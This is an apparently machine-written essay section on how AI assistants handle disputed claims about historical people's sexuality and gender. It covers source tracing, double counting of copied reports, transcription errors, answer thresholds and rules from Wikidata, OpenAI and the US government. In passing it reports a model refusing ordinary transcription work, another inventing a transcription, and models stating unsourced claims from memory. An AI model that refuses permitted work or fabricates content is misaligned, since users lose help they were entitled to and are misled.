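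*DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search tools, found that citation accuracy was only 40–68% in three AI search engines. Among the "deep research" modes it tested, which read many pages before writing a report, GPT-5's reached 79% and Gemini's 40%. Between 55% and 95% of the answers from these modes were one-sided, which is a serious fault when the question is about a disputed identity.

Other tests have produced higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites one benchmark in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests used different questions and scoring rules, so the results can't be used to rank the products, but they suggest that a user should open the link before relying on it.

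Even when an assistant searches the web, some sentences in its answer may not be based on any page it found. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that most claims traceable to a page were supported by one the assistant cited. Other claims came from pages it had retrieved but not cited, and some matched no retrieved page and may have come from the model's memory. These last claims were less accurate. An answer about Walatta Petros could therefore link to the English translation for a quotation and then add from memory, in the same paragraph, that she was a lesbian.

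### Do models notice that sources share an origin?

Several pages that support a claim may all have taken it from the same source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had passed a check for correctness, but in 85 of them (33.2%), the pages cited in support of a claim took their information from a single original source, or "evidence root". In another 32, the retrieved pages contradicted one another and the answer didn't mention it.

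Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether copies make models more likely to accept a false claim as true. They made up 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could rely only on the supplied reports. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small models that run on an ordinary computer.

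| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, plus a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The small models treated copies as confirmation even when told that the copies were one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when told that the three identical copies were one source. But it still accepted 36% when told that differently worded reports were rewrites of one story. The 36% result matters more for history, because writers of popular articles usually put the story in their own words.

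Software that compares texts has the same weakness. The program Metales and colleagues used could link 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original article, but none of the versions a language model had reworded.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a larger model. Doctors often publish several papers about one clinical trial. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 which of two papers came from an independent trial, it answered correctly ten times out of ten on each of three medical topics. When they asked it in a separate conversation to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation every time, although it never counted an exact repeat that way.

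Two other studies support this. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models strongly discount exact repetition. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used 1,635 controversial questions and found that rewording an argument could persuade models more than adding separate support. Models apparently discount exact copies much more readily than reworded ones.

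A more recent model is not necessarily better at taking account of whether sources are independent. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) varied whether reports rested on independent evidence and measured how often 13 models changed their choice between two answers. Varying independence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol's choices depended far more on the timing of the reported events and on which source had been right more often in the past, which historians seldom know for medieval chroniclers.

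The best models can do the arithmetic if someone tells them how the reports are related. In an experiment by Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, each report was right 65% of the time, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 65/35, or about 1.86. Suppose three reports from one source agree, and the claim starts at 50%:

- If the reports err independently, their ratios multiply to 6.4 and the claim rises to 86%.
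- If they are pure copies, the ratio stays at 1.86 and the claim rises only to 65%.
- If their errors are partly linked, with a correlation of 0.3, the three are worth 1.7 independent reports and the claim rises to 74%.

Given these figures, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol counted the partly linked reports as 1.7 independent reports, which is almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three pure copies as nearly three independent reports.

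Shao and colleagues also tried telling the models to count each source only once. This made Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate when the reports had the same source label but erred independently, because the models discarded real evidence. In practice, historians aren't given the correlation between two chronicles, so an assistant has to find out how the chronicles are related before it can combine their evidence.

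### When documents disagree

An assistant may also find pages that contradict one another. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things, with each version attributed to a made-up source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation.

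Repetition overturned this order. When the researchers showed a social media user's version twice and a government agency's version once, all 13 models leaned towards the social media user's version, even though both copies came from the same account. Telling the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Most of the models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when it was an option.

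Ranking sources by type and counting pages are both poorly suited to disputed history. A museum and several newspapers supported the claim that Elagabalus was transgender, while individual classicists doubted it. A model that ranked those sources by type would favour the museum's claim, and one that counted pages would favour it even more.

Sources in different languages may also disagree, and a search in only one language won't reveal this. For example, the 2015 English translation describes the young women in Walatta Petros's community as lustful, while an Amharic translation describes them as only playing. An assistant that searched in just one of these languages could report that translation's reading as settled. The Misinformation Review study can't show how often this happens, because the researchers used English prompts even in Switzerland.

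### Can models read the originals?

An assistant could avoid some of these problems by reading the original document. Printed documents are now fairly easy for machines to read. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports that only 1.53% of characters in scanned historical newspapers were wrong after a language model had corrected the text. Some smaller models added text instead of repairing it.

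Handwriting is much harder, and the difficulty varies with its age and script. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) cites character error rates of 5–7% for eighteenth- and nineteenth-century English manuscripts. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model on the handwritten pages of the multilingual benchmark *METATR* (2026), got 28.5% of characters wrong. *ATHAAR* (2026) tested models on medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 16–22% of characters wrong, but its error rate for whole words was three to four times as high, since one misplaced dot can change an Arabic word.

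A historical dispute can also depend on a single character. In the manuscripts about Walatta Petros, one letter separates "being lustful" from "leading". A model that misread 16–22% of characters would misread that letter about once in every five or six attempts, if errors fell evenly across a page.

Rykener's interrogation survives on a medieval English roll, and researchers have tested models on similar documents. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports that in December 2025, GPT-5.1 could not transcribe the researchers' collection of legal records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to try, and Grok 4.1 invented a transcription. Gemini 3 Pro transcribed three cases acceptably, with fewer than 30% of words wrong, but returned the wrong number of lines for nine others and nothing for two. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced no usable transcriptions, so newer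 models may already do better.

A low error rate can also hide a serious mistake. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that a model can write plausible words that the page does not support, with little effect on the usual scores. If a model transcribed a 1,000-word confession perfectly except for three invented words, its word error rate would be 0.3%, even if those three words were the ones that named the act.

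Even a perfect transcription would not settle whether the disputed Ge'ez verb in Walatta Petros's biography is a metaphor.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

The best response to these failures is to trace the claim to its origin before answering. Historians ordinarily follow the steps below, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on an AI assistant. Suppose a user asks whether Matthias Orvel, a fifteenth-century German goldsmith, secretly married a man called Peter. Orvel and all the sources about him are invented for this example. A search finds the story on five web pages: an online encyclopedia, a newspaper feature, a tourist board's site and two lists of gay people in history.

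1. **Find the earliest source.** The assistant follows each page's references back, and searches for distinctive phrases where a page gives none. The tourist board copied the encyclopedia, which cites the newspaper. The newspaper and both lists share a phrase with a blog post from 2011. The blogger cites an 1887 edition of the town's wills, which contains Orvel's will of 1467.

2. **Group the copies.** All five pages date the will to 1476, as the blogger did. Five writers are unlikely to have made the same slip separately, so the shared error confirms that they copied. The assistant now has one source, the will, and none of the pages adds anything to it. Its instructions should demand this step explicitly. In two later tests by Krishna and colleagues, telling GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial reduced its double counting from four times in five to zero, and it still gave credit to the independent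 trial.

3. **Check the original wording.** In the Latin, Orvel leaves his house to Peter, his *socius*, with whom he has lived for twenty years. *Socius* can mean a business partner or a companion. The blogger translated it as "life partner", and the newspaper turned that into "husband". The will contains nothing about a marriage.

4. **Look for a scholarly reply.** The assistant searches for the edition and for other spellings of Orvel's name, because a historian who discusses the will may never have heard of the supposed marriage. It finds a 1998 article on goldsmiths' wills. According to the abstract, craftsmen in the town often used *socius* for the co-owner of a workshop.

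5. **Search in the language of the source, and in the language of the place.** A search in German finds an article by a local historian, who quotes the same will but has also read two other records. A guild ledger lists Peter as co-owner of the workshop, and a burial register puts both men in one grave. The assistant should not count the will again, but the ledger and the register are new evidence.

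6. **Report what was out of reach.** The manuscript of the will is not online, and the assistant could read only the abstract of the 1998 article. The user should know this, because the 1887 editor may have shortened the will, as A. H. Thomas shortened the record of Rykener's interrogation.

The search led from the five pages to three records, which show that the men shared a house, a workshop and a grave. None of the records mentions a wedding, and *socius* could describe business partners, lovers or men who were both. An assistant that trusted the five pages would have told the user that Orvel had a husband, and one that stopped searching after the fourth step would probably have called Peter a colleague.

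## How much evidence should an assistant require?

The records of Matthias Orvel and Peter don't settle whether the two men were lovers, but a user may still want a yes or a no. How much evidence an assistant needs before giving either answer depends partly on how much harm a wrong yes or a wrong no would do.

### What each mistake costs

Overstatement gives people false history, and a memorable falsehood can make them overlook the rest of a person's life. Lord Cornbury was a governor for seven years, but people remember him for wearing women's clothes in public, which he probably never did.

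Some historical people are sacred to people living today. If Woldeyes is right that the English translation of Walatta Petros's biography sexualises a saint, the people it hurts include members of the Ethiopian Orthodox Church. Debele and Halperin raise a different objection, that a modern reading or label can impose foreign categories on people of the past.

Overstatement can also discredit sound queer history. The translation of the saint's biography is probably right, but Woldeyes's article attacks both it and Belcher's speculation that the saint herself desired women. A reader who sees how weak the speculation is may reject the translation too. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

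An assistant can repeat earlier censorship by leaving out a historical person's sexuality. If it omits Anne Lister's affairs because the subject seems delicate, it keeps them from its users, just as John Lister kept them from historians by hiding her diaries. The York petitioners objected to a milder omission, a plaque that left out the word "lesbian".

Erasure also makes one identity look like the norm. Judith Bennett criticises historians on these grounds for assuming that medieval women were heterosexual. The essay *Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata* extends the criticism to Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit. Straight people don't have to come out, so few entries record that anyone is straight, and readers take a blank to mean heterosexual. The essay also describes the Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ terms for library catalogues, whose editors argue that correcting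 such gaps works against the "symbolic annihilation" of marginalised groups.

People who fear erasure also object to unequal standards of proof. Bennett says, for example, that historians accept "capitalist" for a sixteenth-century banker but demand a perfect match before they accept "lesbian". The contrast is starker on Wikidata, where, according to the essay, bots (automatic editing programs) filled in "male" or "female" for many people based on their first names. A bot working that way would have recorded John Rykener as male without using the confession. To record a sexual orientation, however, editors need an unambiguous statement or a consensus of historians.

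### A rule for answering yes or no

Suppose the assistant can answer only yes or no, perhaps because the user is filling in a spreadsheet. Let c_o be the cost of stating a falsehood (overstatement) and c_e the cost of withholding a truth (erasure). The assistant does least harm on average if it follows this rule:

state the claim if its probability > c_o / (c_o + c_e)

To see why, let p be the probability that the claim is true. A "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its average harm is (1 − p) × c_o. A "no" is wrong with probability p, so its average harm is p × c_e. The "yes" does less harm on average when (1 − p) × c_o < p × c_e, which rearranges to the rule.

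If stating a falsehood and withholding a truth are equally harmful, the threshold for answering yes is a 50% chance that the claim is true. If a falsehood is three times as harmful, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Suppose 100 claims each have a 60% chance of being true. Answering yes to all of them produces about 40 falsehoods, and answering no withholds about 60 truths. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, yes is better. If each falsehood is three times as harmful, the 40 falsehoods do as much harm as 120 withheld truths, so no is better.

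In the invented example, there was a 25% chance that the duke in the medieval chronicle had a male lover. The rule would allow an assistant to answer "yes" only if erasure were more than three times as harmful as overstatement.

"No" is a false statement if the duke did have a male lover, even though it can feel like the cautious answer. Someone who cares only about avoiding false statements should therefore treat both errors as equally bad and use a threshold of 50%. A higher threshold requires a reason to think that a false "yes" does more harm than a false "no".

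Most users don't insist on one word, so the assistant can usually give an answer that leaves the matter open and describes the evidence. Such an answer has a cost too, since it takes longer to read and doesn't settle anything. Suppose that cost is 1 and a wrong "yes" or "no" costs 10:

- A flat "yes" is best if the claim is more than 90% likely.
- A flat "no" is best if the claim is less than 10% likely.
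- Between those figures, the assistant should leave the matter open.

If the harm of a wrong "yes" is set at 30 instead, the upper threshold rises to about 97% and the lower one stays at 10%. These numbers are invented, but for any plausible choice the open range between the thresholds is wide, and most thinly sourced claims about identity fall inside it. The claim that Anne Lister had sex with women falls above it, because her diaries make the claim so likely that calling it uncertain would waste the user's time and mislead them.

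An assistant needs a lot of evidence to answer a flat yes or no, but far less to mention a claim and describe the evidence for it. If a user asks about a claim, the assistant should discuss it even if it is only 5% likely, because the user has already heard it and may want to know how weak it is. If a user asks for a short biography and doesn't raise the topic, the assistant should usually leave out a claim that weak, because something else would be a better use of the space.

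### Should costs affect the answer at all?

The best argument for considering the harm a mistake would do is that nobody can avoid it. Anyone who answers yes or no has to decide how much evidence is enough, and ignoring the harm amounts to treating a wrong yes and a wrong no as equally bad. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists face this choice whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how sure they need to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

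Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave decisions to the people who have to act. An assistant is often well placed to do this, since it is talking to one person, who can ask follow-up questions.

Letting the assistant decide how bad each kind of error is also raises a practical problem. Woldeyes and the York petitioners would presumably weigh the errors very differently, and both might use the same assistant. A developer who thought overstatement four times as bad as erasure would set the threshold at 80%, while one who thought the reverse would set it at 20%. Their assistants would give opposite answers from the same evidence for any claim with a probability between 20% and 80%, and users would not see why.

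Prejudice can also enter through how a developer weighs the harm of different mistakes. Suppose a developer thinks that wrongly calling someone gay is three times as harmful as missing that they were gay, because many people would take it as an insult, but treats the two mistakes as equally harmful when the claim is that someone was straight. The assistant would then require a 75% probability to call someone gay and only 50% to call someone straight, a higher standard of proof for gay people because other people dislike them.

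A report that a living person is gay, whether true or false, can lose them a job or put them in danger. It can't harm a medieval goldsmith in those ways. It is reasonable to have stricter rules for the living than for the dead, as long as the assistant doesn't then apply the stricter rules to everyone.

An assistant should not adjust the probability it reports to account for the harm an error could cause. Suppose a museum curator wants to be at least 75% sure before putting a claim on a plaque, and the evidence supports the claim at 80%. The assistant, wary of overstatement, tells her 70%. She leaves the claim off, although by her own standard she should have included it. She had already allowed for the harm of a false plaque when she set her threshold, and the assistant counted that harm again.

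The adjustment also makes the assistant miscalibrated, since claims it reports at 70% would be true 80% of the time. And it can help only one kind of user, whereas an honest 80% is useful both to a novelist who wants a plausible story and might accept 20%, and to an encyclopedia editor who might want 95%.

An assistant can reasonably research a claim more thoroughly when more is at stake. If a claim matters a great deal to a living community, that is a good reason to search in another language or check a second translation before answering. The extra research may raise or lower the probability that the claim is true, but only because of what the assistant finds.

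### Rules for filling in a database

Wikidata, the database in the essay, has a field for sexual orientation, P91. According to CityGraph's *sexual orientation (P91)*, a copy of the definition on another wiki, the field can be used only if the person stated their orientation "unambiguously" or historians "widely agreed" on it after the person's death.

*Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata* grants that the rule is well intended, since it protects people from being outed and discourages speculation about a private matter. But the paper objects that queerness is often ambiguous, so requiring an unambiguous statement will leave out many queer people. The problem is worse for earlier centuries. Nobody in the Middle Ages could have said "I am homosexual", because the word didn't exist, so including medieval people depends almost entirely on agreement among historians. That condition is hard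 to apply when only two or three historians have written about someone.

The definition also makes orientation relative to the person's "declared gender". Editors therefore can't classify Elagabalus's desire for men without first deciding the emperor's gender, because the desire would count as gay for a man and straight for a woman. The only evidence of a declaration is Cassius Dio's hostile anecdote.

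The essay compared Wikidata with the LGBTQ Religious Archives Network, a website with over 650 profiles of leaders in LGBTQ religious movements. About two thirds of them had no Wikidata entry. Among those who did, excluding people the website lists as allies, only 18.4% had an entry recording a queer gender or orientation. Some of this gap must come from missing work by volunteers, because the entries were incomplete in other ways too. Only 38.6% recorded a religion, although these were religious leaders. The figures can't show how much of the gap comes from the rule, so they aren't strong evidence that the bar is too high.

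In 2020 a bot removed a large number of P91 (sexual orientation) entries from Wikidata. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikidata*, a page where volunteers organised the response, calls this a "mass erasure" and says that many of the people were out. The volunteers listed the deleted entries and planned to restore them at an online event that year, using the hashtag #wewillnothide. They accepted that every entry needed a source and told one another not to restore any without one, but they objected that someone had deleted the entries when sources would have been easy to find.

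The deleted entries lacked citations, but not necessarily evidence. A modern singer who has discussed her girlfriend in fifty interviews has no citation in the database until somebody adds one. Bulk deletion treats her the same as a medieval abbess whose sexuality a blogger has guessed at. Since few entries recorded anyone as straight, deleting unsourced orientations would have mainly affected queer people even if the bot applied the rule evenly.

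One participant linked to a discussion about sexual orientation and the European Union's data protection law, which suggests that privacy was part of the argument. That law protects living people, so it would be a reason to remove unsourced entries about them, but not about the dead. The same participant mentioned a similar removal in 2016.

Restoring the entries was slow because the volunteers had to find a source for each person, and the page with the list took so long to load that one of them gave up. The job was still unfinished in May 2021, so they tried again, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *wikidata : Unsourced_sexual_orientation* (2021). Somebody later closed the original task, saying the event was over. A bot can make thousands of deletions in the time a person needs to check one, so a mistaken bulk removal takes far more work to undo than to make.

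During the restoration, one volunteer disagreed with a proposal to require more than a same-gender marriage as evidence that a person wasn't heterosexual. The proposal has some merit, because people marry for many reasons. But biographers routinely infer from a man's marriage to a woman that he was straight, so an editor who adopts the stricter standard should apply it to both kinds of marriage.

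Wikipedia has a guideline on when editors may categorise people by sexual orientation in the lists at the foot of an article. They may categorise a living person only if that person has publicly identified with the orientation and it is relevant to their public life. For the dead, reliable published sources must agree that the description fits. The guideline gives Shakespeare as an example of someone whose sexuality scholars don't agree on enough to categorise him. Editors can still discuss his sexuality, and Wikipedia has a long article on it.

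A high standard of evidence makes sense for a category, because a category can't express "probably". An assistant's answer is much more like an article, which can explain the uncertainty. An assistant that refused to discuss the sonnets Shakespeare addressed to a young man because Shakespeare isn't in the category would be misapplying a rule meant for categories. It would be just as wrong to treat a blank sexual orientation field in Wikidata as evidence that someone was straight, since the field is blank for most people whatever their orientation.

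### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the spec is partly a target, and models don't yet follow it perfectly. The October 2025 version doesn't mention the identities of historical people, but several of its rules apply to claims about them.

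OpenAI tells the assistant to describe the significant views on a disputed topic fairly and to give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidence. This works well when widely accepted views are also well supported. That may not be the case with Elagabalus, because repetition made the museum's claim more widely accepted without adding evidence. In such cases an assistant should rely on the evidence and on how widely a view is accepted by people who have examined that evidence.

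The assistant also must not avoid a topic just because it is sensitive. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarising subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", which is close to Bennett's argument about silence. OpenAI also acknowledges the criticism that neutrality can mean staying neutral on things some people find morally wrong.

For uncertainty, OpenAI ranks the possible results from best to worst:

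1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The ranking doesn't settle how sure an assistant must be, so a developer also has to choose the size of the penalties. Suppose an assistant half remembers the name of the mayor who questioned Rykener. It scores 5 points for a confident right answer, 4 for a hedged right answer, 0 for saying it doesn't know, −4 for a hedged wrong answer and −10 for a confident wrong answer. It should give the name confidently if it is more than about 86% sure, hedge between 50% and 86%, and say it doesn't know below 50%. If a confident wrong answer scored −5 instead, the ranking would be the same, but the assistant should give the name confidently whenever it is more than 50% sure, and never hedge.

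Like calibration, the ranking works best for statements that someone can check, such as the mayor's name, and less well for Rykener's gender.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes a similar case, in which a user asks why one company wants to buy another and neither company has explained. OpenAI approves of an answer that passes on what reports suggest, offers a possible reason and adds that nobody has confirmed it. It marks as violations an answer that states the reason as fact and one that says only that the reason is hard to know and all speculation. If the question were about a dead goldsmith's sexuality or gender, the first violation would overstate the evidence and the second would come close to erasure.

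OpenAI also wants the assistant to apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations". In its example, a geometry proof should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The passage is mainly about helping users make decisions, but extending it to history is a small step and seems fair. Testers could test for this consistency with matched-evidence pairs, which are questions with the same evidence but different identities. In another example, a user asks what to ask "my nurse" before a procedure, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the assistant calls the nurse "her". An assistant that gives an unmarried medieval merchant a wife makes the same kind of assumption.

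Nobody using the model can override the rule about consistent standards. Developers and users can override the rule about objectivity, and even an implied request can override the rule about expressing uncertainty. In one example, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI accepts a one-sided answer even though the user may not know about the instruction. A developer could presumably build a history assistant with a fixed view of Walatta Petros in a similar way. OpenAI warns that some intentional deception of this kind breaks its usage policies.

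OpenAI updated the document again in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the new version clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Questions about historical people, such as "When did Matthias Orvel marry Peter?", often contain such premises.

### The US government's rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions and applies only to the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to put historical accuracy first and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", bars them from slanting their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

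The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures. The order doesn't name the model, but the description fits Google's Gemini. Google stopped Gemini from producing pictures of people in February 2024. The company said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

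Gemini's mistake was to contradict strong evidence, since the race of the Founding Fathers is thoroughly documented. Supporters of the order can fairly cite it as proof that a developer's good intentions can override the historical record. But getting George Washington right does not help an assistant decide what to say about thinly sourced claims, such as those about Elagabalus. Pictures also can't express doubt as easily as words. An image generator that draws Rykener has to choose a face and clothes, much as an assistant limited to yes or no has to choose an answer.

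The order also cites a model that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The *Model Spec* includes nearly the same question with "Yes" as the approved answer, so OpenAI and the White House agree that misgendering someone would be acceptable in that case.

The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is a good rule for the claims discussed here. It is a reason not to tell a user that Elagabalus was certainly a transgender woman, or that the emperor certainly wasn't. But it doesn't specify how incomplete the information must be before the rule applies, and information about medieval people is almost always incomplete.

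The neutrality condition is more awkward. The order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory and "transgenderism". A strict official might conclude that a model breaks the rule by mentioning Ruth Mazo Karras's suggestion that we think of Rykener as a transgender person. But omitting the suggestion would withhold relevant scholarship, which is hard to reconcile with truth-seeking.

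The threshold rule shows how this could distort answers. If a company breaks the terms of its contract and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model. Suppose a company thinks officials are nine times as likely to punish it for mentioning a transgender reading as for leaving one out. If it weighs the two mistakes by that risk, it will want to be 90% sure the reading is correct before including it. This is a prediction about incentives, not a report of what any company has done.

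The official guidance is more restrained than the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, repeats both of the order's conditions but drops the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported that the memo uses "woke" only when citing the order's title, and compared the memo to the government's treatment of high-risk contracts. But according to the same article, David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, had said the order was aimed mainly at DEI.

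The order also lets companies meet the neutrality condition by disclosing their models' instructions, specifications or tests. A public document like the *Model Spec* could do this. Disclosure is a sensible remedy for hidden thresholds, because users who know a developer has chosen an 80% threshold can allow for it.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, according to Government Executive (2025). The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires the department's buyers to put both conditions into all new requests and orders for language models. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reported similar guidance for the military in October.

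Some of the criticism has come from the companies that would have to comply. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the government, drafted standard contract terms for AI. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had major objections to the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) described how the agency acted on some of the public comments before it issued the terms around the start of October. A few days later, in *'Hallelujah'*, Will (2026) found that some commenters were relieved but still worried about how the terms would work in practice.

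### One woman under every rule

An invented case shows where these rules give different answers. Ingrith Dahl was a Norwegian shipowner who died in 1612. In 1598 a court fined her and a woman called Marta for living together "as man and wife". In her one surviving letter to Marta, Dahl calls her "my only heart". Three historians believe the two were lovers. A fourth thinks a business rival invented the charge, and that friends often used such phrases in letters. Suppose a careful reading of this evidence gives a 70% chance that Dahl loved women, and a user asks an assistant whether she did.

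| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Yes or no, with equal costs | Yes, because 70% is above 50% |
| Yes or no, with a falsehood three times as costly | No, because 70% is below 75% |
| Wikidata's orientation field | Probably blank, since Dahl never stated it and one historian in four disagrees |
| Wikipedia's categories | Probably none, though an article could describe the dispute |
| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Most historians who have studied her think so, with the reason why one doesn't |
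| Executive Order 14319 | An answer that admits the uncertainty |

The forced answers are opposites, although nobody disagrees about the evidence. The two databases leave Dahl out, and a reader who finds nothing there will probably assume she was straight, which is only 30% likely even if we count every other possibility as straight. The *Model Spec* and the executive order lead to much the same answer, which is the best in the table because it gives the user information the others omit.

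Now suppose that the letter is the same, but the partner was a man called Martin and the court fined the couple for living together outside marriage. Both databases would probably still leave Dahl's orientation blank, but the blank would now do no harm, since the reader's assumption is likely to be right.

An assistant can reasonably be more confident that Dahl loved Martin than that she loved Marta. Most women desired men, so the prior is higher, and the same court record and letter might raise the probability to 95%. But the threshold for stating either as fact should be the same. If the assistant says without qualification that Dahl loved Martin when the probability is 95%, it should be willing to say just as plainly that she loved Marta if new evidence, such as a diary, raises that probability to 95%. If it still wrote "close friends", it would be requiring more proof of love between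 women than of love between a woman and a man.

The *Model Spec* and the executive order can lead to different answers if the question is about gender. Suppose the court also recorded that Dahl wore men's clothes in port and used the name Ingar, and that one historian has suggested Dahl lived as a man. Under the *Model Spec*, the assistant should report the suggestion, who made it and how much evidence supports it. The order's truth-seeking condition supports the same answer. But a company worried about the order's reference to "transgenderism" might train its model to mention the clothes and leave out the historian's interpretation. The answer would be true but would omit a relevant view, which OpenAI would call a lie of omission if it materially changed the user's understanding.

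If Dahl were alive, an assistant with the same evidence should instead decline to guess her orientation, because the answer could harm her and she can speak for herself. Wikidata and Wikipedia likewise wouldn't let editors record it unless she had stated it herself, whatever a court or a letter suggested.

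## How should the answer be worded?

If an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that Ingrith Dahl loved women, it could say that she "probably" did. That roughly conveys the probability but leaves out the reason for the doubt, which the user needs to understand what could change the answer. There are four common reasons for doubt about historical identities, and each calls for different wording.

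| Reason for doubt | Example | Suitable wording | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant may misremember | Who questioned John Rykener | "I think it was the mayor, John Fressh, but I'm answering from memory" | A search |
| The record is thin | What Elagabalus asked to be called | "The only source is Cassius Dio, whose patron was the next emperor" | A new find |
| Scholars disagree | What Walatta Petros saw young women doing | "The translators read the verb as lust, but some Ethiopian church scholars take it as a metaphor" | Better evidence about the verb |
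| The modern label may not fit | Whether Anne Lister was a lesbian | "She wrote that she loved only women, but she never used the word" | Agreement on what the label means |

"It is debated" is a poor phrase because it could replace almost any of these. If an assistant says it is debated whether Anne Lister was a lesbian, many readers will think historians doubt that she slept with women, though none do. If it says the same about Elagabalus, readers will imagine a body of evidence with experts on each side, when there is only one hostile anecdote. The phrase also lets an assistant sound well informed about nearly anyone, even when it can't retrieve any of the evidence.

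When an assistant calls a claim debated, it should say who disagrees with whom, and about what. If it can't name anyone on one side, it should look for someone or stop calling the matter a debate.

There is often more than one reason for caution about the same person, and the answer should start with the most important. For Elagabalus, it should first say that the only witness against him was an enemy, because once a user knows that, it matters less whether the word "transgender" can be applied to a Roman.

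Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make a similar point about models in general in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. A single confidence score can't show the user whether a model is unsure because the question is ambiguous or because it doesn't know the answer. But they set contested claims aside, and most experiments on how models express doubt use questions with known answers, so this research is mainly about the assistant's memory.

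### Do hedges match a model's confidence?

Researchers usually estimate a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question many times. If nine of ten further answers are consistent with the first, its confidence in that answer is about 90%. A hedge is called faithful if it matches this figure, whether or not the answer is true.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) scored how well models' wording matched their confidence, from 0 to 1, on ten sets of questions. Even with prompts designed to help, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. The researchers then trained two much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters each, to attach an accurate confidence score to every sentence. The training gave extra weight to good answers when the model had also correctly judged how well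 its scores matched its confidence. A second model turned the scores into hedges. The small models reached 0.82 and 0.83, so developers can train models to express their confidence more accurately. Newer commercial models may already be better at it.

A model could also use hedging words in its own consistent way, so that "perhaps" always means 80% confidence, and users might learn those meanings. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency and found that the meanings shift with the subject. When they predicted GPT-5's confidence from its phrasing, they were off by an average of 11 percentage points within one set of questions, and by 26 points when they applied the same meanings to another set.

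Most of the models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. A user can therefore learn something from the presence of a hedge, but much less from the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

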